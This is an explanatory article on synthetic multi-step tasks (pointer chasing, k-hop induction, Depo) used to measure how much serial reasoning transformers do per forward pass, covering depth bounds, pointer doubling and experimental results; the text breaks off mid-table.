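# Synthetic tasks with a known number of dependent steps as tests of transformer reasoning

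## Dependent steps, layers and parallel shortcuts

A synthetic multi-step task is an artificial problem built from a known number of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before it. A typical task gives a list of links between numbers and the instruction to start at one number and follow six links. Researchers use such tasks to measure how much step-by-step work a transformer, the type of neural network behind present-day large language models, can do before it produces an output. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can often solve a task with more steps than layers, because many chains of steps can be regrouped into a few rounds of parallel work. The relation between the number of steps in a task and the number of layers a network needs therefore varies from task to task.

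### One forward pass

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in synthetic tasks, single symbols. Each token occupies one position. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through its layers, and converts the final vector at each position into a prediction, usually of the next token. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

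In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the "residual stream". Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so information stays there unless a later layer removes it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a small feedforward network, usually called the MLP, which works on each position separately.

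Attention itself is a weighted average. From its own vector, each position *i* computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. The network compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* that *i* may look at (in a language model, itself and the positions before it) and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

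If nearly all the attention weight falls on one position *j*, the operation is a lookup that retrieves what *j* holds for position *i*. If the weight spreads evenly, the result is an average, from which the MLP can recover a count. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel.

All the heads in a layer read the vectors produced by the previous layer, so no head can use what another head in the same layer retrieves. If the lookup at position 9 depends on information from position 5 to determine which position to consult next, the second lookup can't happen until the next layer. Information therefore moves between positions only once per layer, and a chain of lookups followed one link at a time uses one layer per link.

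The same constraint applies to anything a model has to keep up to date while it reads. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) argues that if the state after input *t* depends on the state after input *t* − 1, a network that updates the state one input at a time computes each new state in a deeper layer than the last and eventually runs out of layers. Its example is a story about a man with a fishing pole who drives to "the bank". Lepori and colleagues had found that in Gemma 2 9B, the vector for such an ambiguous word represents a single meaning only in deep layers. The shallow layers at later words cannot read from those deep layers, so they may still represent the bank as a financial institution when the model reads a question about a cash machine.

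A model can get around this limit by writing a token and reading it back, which feeds the result of its top layer back in at the bottom. Nothing else in an ordinary transformer carries information from later layers to earlier ones, so Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, expect sufficiently long serial computation to show up in a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer. Between one written token and the next, the depth available is roughly proportional to the number of layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that this number has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models,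 including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Nominal step count and parallel depth

A dependent step is a step of the obvious algorithm that needs the result of the step before it. The nominal step count is the number of dependent steps the designer built into the task. Parallel depth, by contrast, is the smallest number of successive rounds needed to solve the task when many operations can run at once and resources stay reasonable.

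Adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven dependent steps, because each addition after the first needs the previous result. Adding them in pairs still takes seven additions, but only three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. With somewhat more work, a machine can also compute all the running totals in a logarithmic number of rounds. This procedure, called the associative scan, goes back to research on parallel computers in the 1980s. A classical recurrent network reads its input one item at a time, so its depth is proportional to the input length *n*, while the depth of a scan is proportional to log *n* (*Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models*, 2025).

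The definition needs the condition about resources because, without it, a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a fast solution to any problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by defining a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest equivalent circuit whose size is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count.

The definition of a round is partly a convention. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count operations on at most two numbers, so a sum over *T* positions takes log₂ *T* rounds. At full input length, their upper bounds are 4,490 rounds for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. Most work on synthetic tasks counts layers instead. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) give a good reason for this in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, where they compare a transformer with a network of machines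 that each hold a small part of the input, compute locally, and exchange messages in rounds. A transformer with *R* + 1 layers can simulate any *R*-round procedure on such a network, provided each machine's memory is small enough relative to the input. The machines can in turn simulate an *L*-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to *L*, so layers correspond to rounds of communication up to constant factors.

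### Pointer doubling, worked through

In one example, the numbers 1 to 8 are connected by the links 1→4, 4→7, 7→2, 2→8, 8→3, 3→6, 6→5 and 5→1. The task is to start at 1 and follow six links, so the nominal step count is six. The path goes through 4, 7, 2, 8 and 3 and ends at 6, which is the answer.

Pointer doubling gets there by composing the whole table with itself:

| Start | One hop | Two hops | Four hops |
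|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Round one takes each number and looks up the link of the number it points to, for all eight numbers at once. Number 1 points to 4, and 4 points to 7, so two hops from 1 lead to 7. Round two repeats the lookup on the two-hop links. Two hops lead from 1 to 7 and two more lead from 7 to 8, so four hops from 1 lead to 8. Round three joins the four hops from 1 to 8 with the two hops from 8 to 6, so reaching 6 takes three rounds instead of six steps.

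The method works because composition of functions is associative. If *f* means "follow one link", applying *f* six times gives the same result however the applications are grouped, so (*f* applied twice) followed by (*f* applied four times) is equivalent to following six links one at a time. The links can also differ from step to step. A machine could compose a sequence of six different tables in neighbouring pairs and then compose the results, as long as it kept them in order. For *k* hops through a fixed table, doubling needs about log₂ *k* rounds, or ten for a thousand hops and twenty for a million.

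Following the path one link at a time takes at most six lookups, while doubling takes seventeen: eight to build the two-hop column, eight to build the four-hop column, and one at the end. Only four of the sixteen entries it builds contribute to the answer, but there is no way to tell which four without walking the path. Doubling would therefore be slower on a machine that does one thing at a time. A transformer performs attention at every position in every layer anyway, so the unused entries add no time. Sanford and colleagues prove that a depth proportional to log *k* is enough for a closely related task, k-hop induction. Some arrangements allow a better rate than doubling. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the longest chain that *L* attention layers can cover between the order of 2^(L−1) steps, when the links stand in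 sequence in the prompt, and the order of 3^(L−1).

Composing tables also requires an entry for every state the system might be in, which can make the method impractical. A state that can be one of eight numbers needs only eight entries. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by a fixed local rule, the state is the entire row. A row of *N* on-off cells has 2^N possible configurations, so the tables become far too large. For one such system, Rule 110, which has only eight update rules, no known method is much faster than step-by-step simulation. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call such problems inherently serial and compare them to a hard Sudoku in which each blank depends on the others. Many easy Sudokus may take as much total work as one hard one, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Their classification concerns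 the worst case, and they grant that a parallel method may solve most instances that come up in practice or give a good enough approximate answer.

### Three ways to beat a step count

Regrouping, as in pointer doubling, preserves every step and changes only the bracketing. It is the most general of the legitimate methods because it requires only associativity and a manageable number of states. A layer of the network can hold functions from states to states, and the next layer can compose them before the starting state is known. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that regrouping looks impossible only if one pictures the layers as holding successive states.

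Transformers can need even fewer layers when the steps have special algebraic structure. Suppose each 1 in a string of 0s and 1s flips a switch that is initially off, and the task is to determine whether the switch ends up on. A string of 100 symbols nominally takes 100 steps. But the order of the flips doesn't matter, so a network can count the 1s with one attention head that attends equally to every symbol, then use the MLP to determine whether the count is odd. One layer is enough at any length, provided the MLP can handle every count that occurs. This condition is a serious limitation in practice. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers on strings in which half the symbols were 1s, and accuracy fell as the proportion in the test strings moved away from half. This is consistent with the MLP having memorised the counts that were common in training.

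The pointer example also has an algebraic shortcut. Its eight links form a single loop, so six hops forward lead to the same place as two hops back, and 1←5←6 gives the answer in two lookups. If every instance used a loop of eight, a task labelled as six steps would need only two.

Unlike regrouping and counting, guessing does not compute the answer. A model may have memorised the instance during training, or it may exploit a statistical cue. For example, six hops around a single loop of eight numbers never return to the starting number, so a model that has learned only this fact guesses right one time in seven rather than one in eight. Cues in less careful datasets are much stronger. Much of the machine-learning literature uses "shortcut" for this kind of unwanted regularity. Regrouping and counting are shortcuts in a different sense. They are exact methods, so a model that carries them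 out fully is right on every instance. However, a half-learned exact method, like the parity counter that fails on unfamiliar counts, behaves on new data much as a statistical cue would.

### The formal definition of a shortcut

Liu, Ash and colleagues give a commonly used definition of a shortcut for exact methods. It applies to a system whose state changes with each input symbol and, for every length *T*, a network *f*_T that correctly reproduces the system's states on all inputs of that length. These networks are a shortcut if their depth *D*(*f*_T) is *o*(*T*), which means that *D*(*f*_T)/*T* goes to zero as *T* grows. A constant depth or one proportional to log *T* qualifies, but a depth of *T*/2 does not, even though it is half the depth of a network with one layer per symbol.

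On its own, this allows some uninteresting solutions. A very wide network of constant depth could memorise the answer to every input sequence, but with two symbols and length 100 there are 2^100 sequences, about 10^30. A less crude method has each of √*T* layers carry out √*T* steps by brute force. Each layer then needs to distinguish only 2^10 = 1,024 cases at length 100, but 2^100 at length 10,000. Liu, Ash and colleagues therefore focus on shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the length and with the numbers of states and symbols. "Parallel shortcut" is used here only in this sense.

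The definition applies to a family of networks, one for each length, so no single trained model can satisfy or violate it. An eight-layer model that handles sequences of length 100 has not used one layer per step, but only training models of many depths on many lengths can show whether the number of layers needed grows like log *T*, like √*T* or not at all. Proofs that logarithmic depth suffices establish that suitable weights exist, but Mozer and colleagues object that these proofs do not establish whether training finds them.

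### Why the tasks are artificial

Ordinary reasoning questions are poor tests of how many dependent steps a model can perform. A word problem has no single known number of steps, it may have appeared in the model's training data, and its wording may give the answer away.

In a synthetic task, a short program generates the instances and computes the exact answer to each, including the correct intermediate state after every step. The designer can raise the number of steps from six to seven without changing anything else. If there are enough possible instances, testing on new ones also makes memorisation implausible. A model could memorise all 5,040 ways to link eight numbers in a single loop, but there are more than 10^17 ways to link twenty. In the experiments of Liu, Ash and colleagues, models saw at most a million training sequences of length 100, a tiny fraction of those possible, so high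 accuracy on new sequences had to come from some general method. One drawback of synthetic tasks is that a network trained only on permutations may solve them in a way that a language model, trained on much more varied data, never learns.

### Four complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources they require, and the theorems about transformer depth lean on four of its classes.

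| Class | What it contains | An example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size solve, using gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs | Is the number of 1s in a string odd? |
| NC1 | Problems that circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size solve, using gates with two inputs | What is the product of a sequence of orderings of five objects? |
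| NL | Problems that a machine able to guess solves with an amount of memory logarithmic in the input | Does a path lead from one node of a directed graph to another? |
| P | Problems that an ordinary sequential computer solves in polynomial time | What is the state of a given cell after *N* steps of Rule 110? |

Each class contains the ones above it, and theorists widely believe that each is strictly larger than the last. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) points out that this result rules out solving harder problems at every input length, but a fixed number of layers may still be enough up to some bounded length. For several of these tasks, that bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. The impossibility results also depend on unproven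 assumptions. For example, the claim that no transformer of fixed depth can multiply orderings of five objects at all lengths assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different.

### Looking inside a trained model

Researchers can seldom tell from accuracy alone which method a model uses. A walker and a doubler, for example, give the same answer to the pointer question but go through different intermediate values. At the position where the model computes the answer, a walker would hold 4, 7, 2, 8, 3 and 6 in turn, while a doubler would hold only 4, 7, 8 and 6. Researchers look for these intermediate values with three main tools.

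Probing means training a small classifier to predict a quantity, such as the number three hops ahead, from a model's internal vectors at a given layer. If the classifier succeeds on held-out examples, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it to produce its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, stresses this limitation.

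The logit lens applies the model's own final conversion step to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional prediction at each layer and needs no training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists it among the standard tools. An unreadable result is weak evidence that the information is absent, because early layers can store information in a form that the final step does not decode.

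Activation patching tests whether a component of a model causally affects its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Copying from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Restoring one component has no effect if the behaviour also depends on another that is still corrupted. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, damaging just one has no effect, so an experimenter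 who only damages components one at a time will miss both.

In the pointer task, patching distinguishes the two methods more clearly than a probe can. Just before the final round, the experimenter replaces the vector at number 8 with one from a run in which two hops from 8 lead to 5. A doubler should then output 5 instead of 6, while a walker that has already passed 8 by that layer should still output 6.

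## The k-hop induction task

Unlike the pointer example, whose prompt lists every link, the k-hop induction task hides the links in a string of letters, so a model has to find each link before it can follow it. Sanford and colleagues introduced the task together with their comparison of transformers and networks of machines. They proved how many layers a transformer needs to solve it, assuming one conjecture holds, and then trained small models to see whether they needed the same number.

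### Finding links in a string

Ordinary induction means completing a repeated pair. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text and "Marie" appears again, induction predicts "Curie". Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that do this in small language models. The k-hop task chains k of these completions, each starting from the result of the one before. Sanford and colleagues liken it to answering "What is the profession of John's mother?" from a text that says Helen is a doctor and John's mother is Helen.

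Write Xᵢ for the letter at position *i* of a string X. The definition uses two functions, one for positions and one for letters:

find¹(i) = the largest j ≤ i with Xⱼ₋₁ = Xᵢ, or 0 if there is none

findᵏ(i) = find¹(findᵏ⁻¹(i))

hopₖ(i) = the letter at position findᵏ(i), or "no answer" if findᵏ(i) = 0

In words, find¹ goes back to the latest earlier occurrence of the current letter and then steps one place to the right.

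Sanford and colleagues illustrate this with the string "baebcabebdea", which ends in an *a* at position 12. The previous *a* is at position 6 and is followed by a *b*, so one hop gives *b*. The second hop starts from that *b*, at position 7. The latest *b* before it is at position 4 and is followed by a *c*, so two hops give *c*. There is no earlier *c*, so three hops give no answer. A model that kept only the letter *b*, and not its position, would start the second hop from the end of the string, find the *b* at position 9, and incorrectly answer *d*.

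Hops normally lead to the left, so the path can't loop as it did in the eight-number example, and counting backwards round the loop no longer works as a shortcut. The only exception is a doubled letter, which leaves the pointer where it is, but the training strings in the experiments contain no doubled letters.

### A construction with logarithmic depth

Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down) can compute hopₖ at every position. It needs only one attention head per layer, and its width stays constant as the string grows. The first two layers find the links and the rest apply pointer doubling. The table shows what each position of the string above holds after each layer. A dash means there is nothing to find.

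| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| Layer 1: previous letter | – | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e |
| Layer 2: one hop leads to | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 | 7 |
| Layer 3: two hops lead to | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | – | 8 | 5 |
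| Layer 4: four hops lead to | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – |

The *e* at position 11 has the longest path, through positions 9, 8, 4 and 2. In layer 1, each position copies the letter to its left. In layer 2, position 11 uses these copies to find the latest letter that came after an earlier *e*. That letter is at position 9, so position 11 stores a pointer to 9. In layer 3, it reads position 9, which holds a pointer to 8, and stores 8 as its two-hop pointer. In layer 4, it reads position 8, whose own two-hop pointer leads to position 2, where the letter is *a*. The four hops take four layers, the first two of which find the links.

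The construction reads from an exact position by treating positions as angles on a circle. The key at position *j* is the point at angle 2πj/N, where N is the length of the string, and a query for position *t* is the point at angle 2πt/N. Their dot product is cos(2π(t − j)/N), which equals 1 only when *j* = *t*. The positions next to *t* score lower by only about 2π²/N², or 0.002 at length 100, so the head multiplies all its scores by a large factor to put nearly all the attention weight on *t*. Storing the numbers with about log N bits is enough for this to work.

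When *k* is not a power of two, the proof builds the answer from the binary digits of *k*, and the stated depth is too low for this method. The formula gives three layers for three hops. But a position holds only one-hop pointers after layer 2, and layer 3 can join at most two of those, so three hops need a fourth layer. Rounding the logarithm up instead of down corrects the count, giving twelve layers for a thousand hops, and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

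### The conjecture behind the lower bound

Sanford and colleagues show that no transformer can reduce the number of layers by more than a constant factor if the one-versus-two-cycles conjecture holds. The conjecture is about networks of machines that each have far less memory than the input takes up. It states that such a network needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell whether a graph is one ring of N nodes or two separate rings of N/2. This is unproven, but nobody has found a faster method, and researchers on parallel algorithms routinely build on the conjecture.

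The argument reduces the ring problem to *k*-hop induction. It writes each of the graph's *k* edges as a block of nine symbols, so that two hops move the pointer from one end of the edge to the other. Since hops go only to the left and the edges come in no useful order, the string repeats the whole list of blocks *k*/2 times so that the next edge always lies to the left of the pointer. After *k* hops, the pointer has crossed *k*/2 edges and is back at its starting node if there are two rings, or on the far side if there is one. A transformer that computed hopₖ in very few layers would therefore let the machines quickly distinguish one ring from two.

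The string in this argument has about 4.5k² symbols, so the bound covers only values of *k* up to about the square root of the length. The bound also requires the width times the number of heads to grow more slowly than *k*. In the experiments below, the width is at least 128 and *k* never exceeds 16, so the bound does not constrain models like these. Where it does apply, it determines the depth only up to a constant factor.

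### Recurrent networks and cheaper attention

A recurrent network carries a fixed amount of memory from left to right, while hops run from right to left. Sanford and colleagues base a theorem on this mismatch, using a communication game also called pointer chasing. Each of *k* players holds one table of links, and the answer comes from following a link in player 1's table, then one in player 2's table, and so on. In each round, the players write short messages on a shared blackboard in reverse order, from player *k* to player 1. In the first round, only player 1 can write anything useful, which is where the first link leads. Player 2 can then follow the next link in the second round, player 3 in the third, and so on for *k* rounds. Earlier work on communication complexity had shown that the players need *k* rounds unless their messages are long enough to carry a good part of the tables.

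When the string lists the players' tables in speaking order, each layer of a recurrent network corresponds to one round of the game, and the memory it carries from one table to the next corresponds to a message. A recurrent network therefore needs at least *k* layers or a memory on the order of N/k⁶ bits to solve k-hop. The result also covers state-space models such as Mamba, which process a string the same way when generating text.

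This result applies only to very long strings, because k⁶ is already a million at ten hops. The proof also needs an alphabet of about N/k symbols, and with a small alphabet the obstacle for recurrent networks disappears. For each letter of the alphabet, a recurrent network can store the list of answers that one hop, two hops and so on up to k hops would give if that letter came next. When a letter arrives, its stored list contains all the answers. The network then puts the new letter at the front of that list, drops the last entry if the list is too long, and stores the result as the new list for the letter that preceded the new one. With four letters and sixteen hops, this takes a memory of 64 letters and a single layer. The proven gap between transformers and recurrent networks therefore applies to versions of the task with many symbols, not to the four-letter version used in the experiments.

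Some replacements for attention have the same weakness as recurrent networks. Standard attention compares every pair of positions, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Performer needs less computation because it compresses all keys and values into a fixed-size summary that every query shares. Each player in the game can write a share of that summary on the blackboard, so Performer also needs *k* layers or a very large width. Longformer, in which most positions attend only to a window of neighbours, faces a similar bound. A single layer of standard attention with a chain of thought is also limited, since it has to write at least *k* intermediate tokens unless it is very large.

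Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast attention mechanisms* that a transformer can use less computation than comparing all pairs requires and still solve k-hop in a number of layers proportional to log k. Their method hashes keys into buckets and compares each query only with keys that resemble it. Hashing keeps the ability to pick out one position by its content, which Performer's summary lacks. They tested k-hop only for a single hop, on strings of 100 letters. They trained a model with ordinary attention and then converted it to hashed attention, and the best error rate was about 0.1.

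### What a single layer cannot do

A one-layer transformer of moderate size cannot do even ordinary induction. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that the product of the number of heads, the width and the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the string's length, N. A two-layer transformer can do the task with one head per layer, constant width and about log N bits of precision.

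The proof that a small one-layer network can't do induction is another communication argument. Alice has a string of bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. The network's input interleaves her bits with Bob's markers. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants, and the input ends with another question mark, so induction on the last symbol gives him his bit. In a one-layer network, each head's output is a weighted average, and Alice can add up her share of it without knowing where Bob put the first question mark. She sends him these partial sums, and he finishes the calculation. If the network were small, her message would be shorter than her string and yet let Bob recover any bit of it, which is impossible. The argument holds whatever the network computes from its attention layer's output.

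This bound allows a network to make up for having few heads with more width or precision. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, however, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove that one attention layer with *k* heads cannot perform *k* + 1 hops, however wide or precise it is. They begin by encoding *k* + 1 bits as a string of 4*k* + 3 symbols, each of which depends on at most one bit. Performing *k* + 1 hops on this string reveals whether the number of 1s is odd.

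Each head contributes a fraction to the decision, and both the numerator and the denominator are sums of terms that involve at most one bit. Multiplying through by all *k* denominators, which are positive, gives a polynomial with the same sign as the decision. Every term in it is a product of *k* factors, so it involves at most *k* of the *k* + 1 bits. We can sum this polynomial over all possible inputs, subtracting its value when the input has an odd number of 1s. Flipping a bit that a term doesn't involve leaves the term's value unchanged but reverses the sign with which it is counted, so the total is zero. But if the layer always answered correctly, no input would contribute a negative amount and some would contribute a positive one, so the total would be positive.

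In a single layer of attention with a linear readout and no MLP, the number of heads must grow at least as fast as the number of hops. This lower bound does not directly limit a full one-layer transformer, which has an MLP. It is also far below the best known single-layer construction, which needs a number of heads exponential in the number of hops. The bound still shows a large difference between adding heads and adding layers, because the doubling construction needs only one more single-head layer each time the number of hops doubles.

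### What trained models learned

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers and 0.4 to 4.8 million parameters on strings of 100 positions, using an alphabet of four letters. All the runs fitted on one laptop. A token at the start of each string gave the number of hops, drawn at random from 0 to 16, and the model had to predict the answer at every position. Training took 100,000 steps of 32 strings each, and the main runs used newly generated strings throughout. The error rates exclude positions where the correct output is "no answer", because including them would make tasks with many hops look easy.

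The table shows the largest k that the narrower models (width 128, four heads per layer) handled with small error. For comparison, the last column gives the largest k for a network that uses its first layer to copy the previous letter and each later layer to follow one link.

| Layers | Largest k learned | Reach of one link per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
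| 6 | 16 (the largest tested) | 5 |

The boundaries are fairly sharp. The three-layer model's error rate is below 1% at one and two hops and climbs quickly after that. Sanford and colleagues say the threshold matches their formula, but the formula rounds down and would let five layers handle fifteen hops. The results fit the version that rounds up.

The attention patterns also resemble the construction. On one sixteen-hop input, a head in the first layer of the six-layer model attends to the previous letter. The heads plotted for layers 2 to 6 attend to the positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, where pure doubling would give 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The plotted layer 5 head can't produce the eight-hop pointer that layer 6 uses, because the position three hops back holds pointers that reach at most four hops further, for a total of seven. Some other head must supply the eight-hop pointer. Scores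 averaged over ten inputs show the same general pattern of longer pointers in later layers. One head in the last layer attends 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops back, depending on the number of hops specified in the prompt.

On sixteen hops, the four-layer model gets 61% of the letters wrong, compared with 75% for random guessing among four letters, and its later heads match no pointer. All this evidence shows where the heads attend, but not whether the predictions depend on the information at those positions. Establishing that would take an intervention such as activation patching.

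Models trained on three thousand strings did nearly as well as those trained on an unlimited supply, but most models trained on one thousand overfitted. With one thousand strings, the six-layer model still did much better than the four-layer one at three hops. In its attention maps, heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 each attend one hop back, which suggests that it follows the links one at a time, as a network with layers to spare can do. The same architecture learned something close to doubling from plentiful data, so the method it learns apparently depends on how much data it has.

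### How well the evidence fits a logarithm

The experiment shows that these models aren't limited to following one link per layer, but it is weaker evidence that their reach exactly doubles with each added layer. Only the last three rows of the table distinguish the two patterns, and the last row gives a minimum reach, since nobody tested the six-layer model beyond sixteen hops. A cubic curve through the other four points predicts a reach of 15 for six layers. Because error rates rise gradually past the threshold, results over so few depths can't distinguish exponential growth from a fairly steep polynomial.

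The number of hops a four-layer model can handle depends on more than its depth. Sanford and colleagues repeated the experiment with double the width and twice as many heads, and found that this helped about as much as one extra layer. However, it requires many more parameters. Adding a fifth layer to the narrow four-layer model brings it from 0.8 to 1.0 million parameters, while doubling its width and heads brings it to 3.2 million.

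Both widths also exceed the length of the string. In principle, a vector that wide can store the entire input, which the MLP can then process without further lookups. Sanford and colleagues acknowledge that the four-letter alphabet makes such methods more plausible. In a random string without doubled letters, a letter recurs every four positions on average, so each hop moves about three positions to the left, and sixteen hops cover only about 48 positions.

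Training on all hop counts at once probably helps the models find the doubling method. A model trained on two-hop, four-hop and eight-hop questions gets direct feedback on the intermediate results that doubling uses for sixteen hops. Whether a model would learn to compute these results from sixteen-hop answers alone is a separate question.

Later experiments loosen the link between depth and hops further. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. They used 256 letters, again from an alphabet of four, and obtained these accuracies:

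| Layers in the block | Times applied | Accuracy at 16 hops | Accuracy at 32 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 97.2% | 73.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

A single layer applied six times does as well as six different layers with six times the parameters. This makes sense if the model uses pointer doubling, because every layer of that construction after the second performs the same operation. The task requires multiple rounds of computation, but the rounds can share the same weights.

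But the same figures don't fit the construction's layer count. Doubling needs six layers for sixteen hops and seven for thirty-two, yet a three-layer model reaches 97.2% at sixteen hops and a six-layer model reaches 99.6% at thirty-two. These models either join more than two pointers per layer or exploit regularities in short-alphabet strings, and accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which. The one-layer model's results show that such regularities exist. It scores 49%, almost twice the rate of random guessing, and does no worse at thirty-two hops than at sixteen, which would be odd if it were following the chain.

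Sufficient depth does not guarantee success either. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports a single run on thirty-two hops, with the same length and alphabet, in which an ordinary six-layer transformer reached only 61.3% after 300,000 training steps. Looped models again clearly beat the shallow ones. That run trained the model only on the final answer for one fixed number of hops, so it received no feedback on shorter chains, which may partly explain the gap of 38 percentage points.

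A harder test of whether a model has learned a general method is to give it longer strings than it saw in training. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers that pass this test on one to three hops. C-RASP, a formal model of transformers in which attention can only count symbols, had predicted that the task would be hard, because it can't look up a position by its content. The result is good evidence that transformers can learn content-based lookup that still works on longer strings. It can't show how the models chain their lookups, because walking and doubling need the same number of layers for up to three hops.

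## Chains of lookups in the prompt and in the weights

In k-hop induction, every link the model has to follow is in its input. A question like "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" contains none of the links, so the model has to recall from training that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Both tasks are pointer chasing. A number of layers proportional to log k can be enough when the links are in the prompt, but for stored facts, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the number of layers has to grow in proportion to k.

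### Where a model can keep its tables

Pointer doubling needs a place to store each entry of the table it builds. When the prompt lists the links, each link has its own position, where the model can also store the two-hop and four-hop links that start from the same number. The model can fill in these tables before it reads which number to start from.

Doubling is slightly more complicated in a language model because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If 4→7 comes after 1→4 in the prompt, the position that holds 1→4 can't attend to it. But for any two consecutive links in the chain, the position of the one that comes later in the prompt can attend to the other and store the two-hop link they form, in this case 1→7. Doubling still works, although one position may have to store several partial chains.

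A question about stored facts has no such positions, only a name and some relations, and the weights act as the lookup table. Given a vector that represents "Imagine" and the relation "performer", one layer can produce John Lennon, and a later layer can use that result to find Yoko Ono. To regroup these lookups, the model would have to combine "spouse of" and "performer of" into one relation before it knows the starting item. It could learn a separate table for every pair of relations, but with 100 people and 20 relations, the one-hop tables have 2,000 entries, the two-hop tables 40,000 and the four-hop tables 16 million. It could instead compute the combined table for just the relations in the question. That table has 100 entries and takes about 660 bits, so it could fit into one vector. But the network would then have to compose two whole tables at a single position, instead of having a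 hundred positions each do one lookup.

Stored facts also have to be in the right layer. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deeper layer can't use a fact for the second hop if that fact is stored only in a shallow layer. They trained four-layer and eight-layer transformers on 40,000 facts and on two-hop questions that drew on 95% of them. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions about that 95%, but failed completely on questions that combined two facts from the remaining 5%. In the eight-layer model, the logit lens could recover the intermediate entity even on these questions, so the first hop had worked. Training had not required the model to store a second copy of those facts in deeper layers. Looped models could answer such questions because they can use the same stored facts on every pass.

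Every layer can read links in the prompt, so they don't have this problem. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) notes that failures to combine stored facts do not carry over to facts given in the prompt, and recommends studying the two cases separately.

### Depo: following links around a shuffled ring

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed the Depo task to compare how many hops different architectures can follow without writing down any steps. Each instance is a ring of nodes in random order. The prompt lists the ring's links in shuffled order, followed by up to ten questions. Each question gives a node and a number k, and the answer is the node k links further round.

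| | Depo1 | Depo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ring | 225, 300 or 375 nodes | 75, 100 or 125 nodes |
| Most hops | 8 | 16 |
| Name of a node | 1–2 tokens from a set of 50 | 5–7 tokens from a set of 4 |

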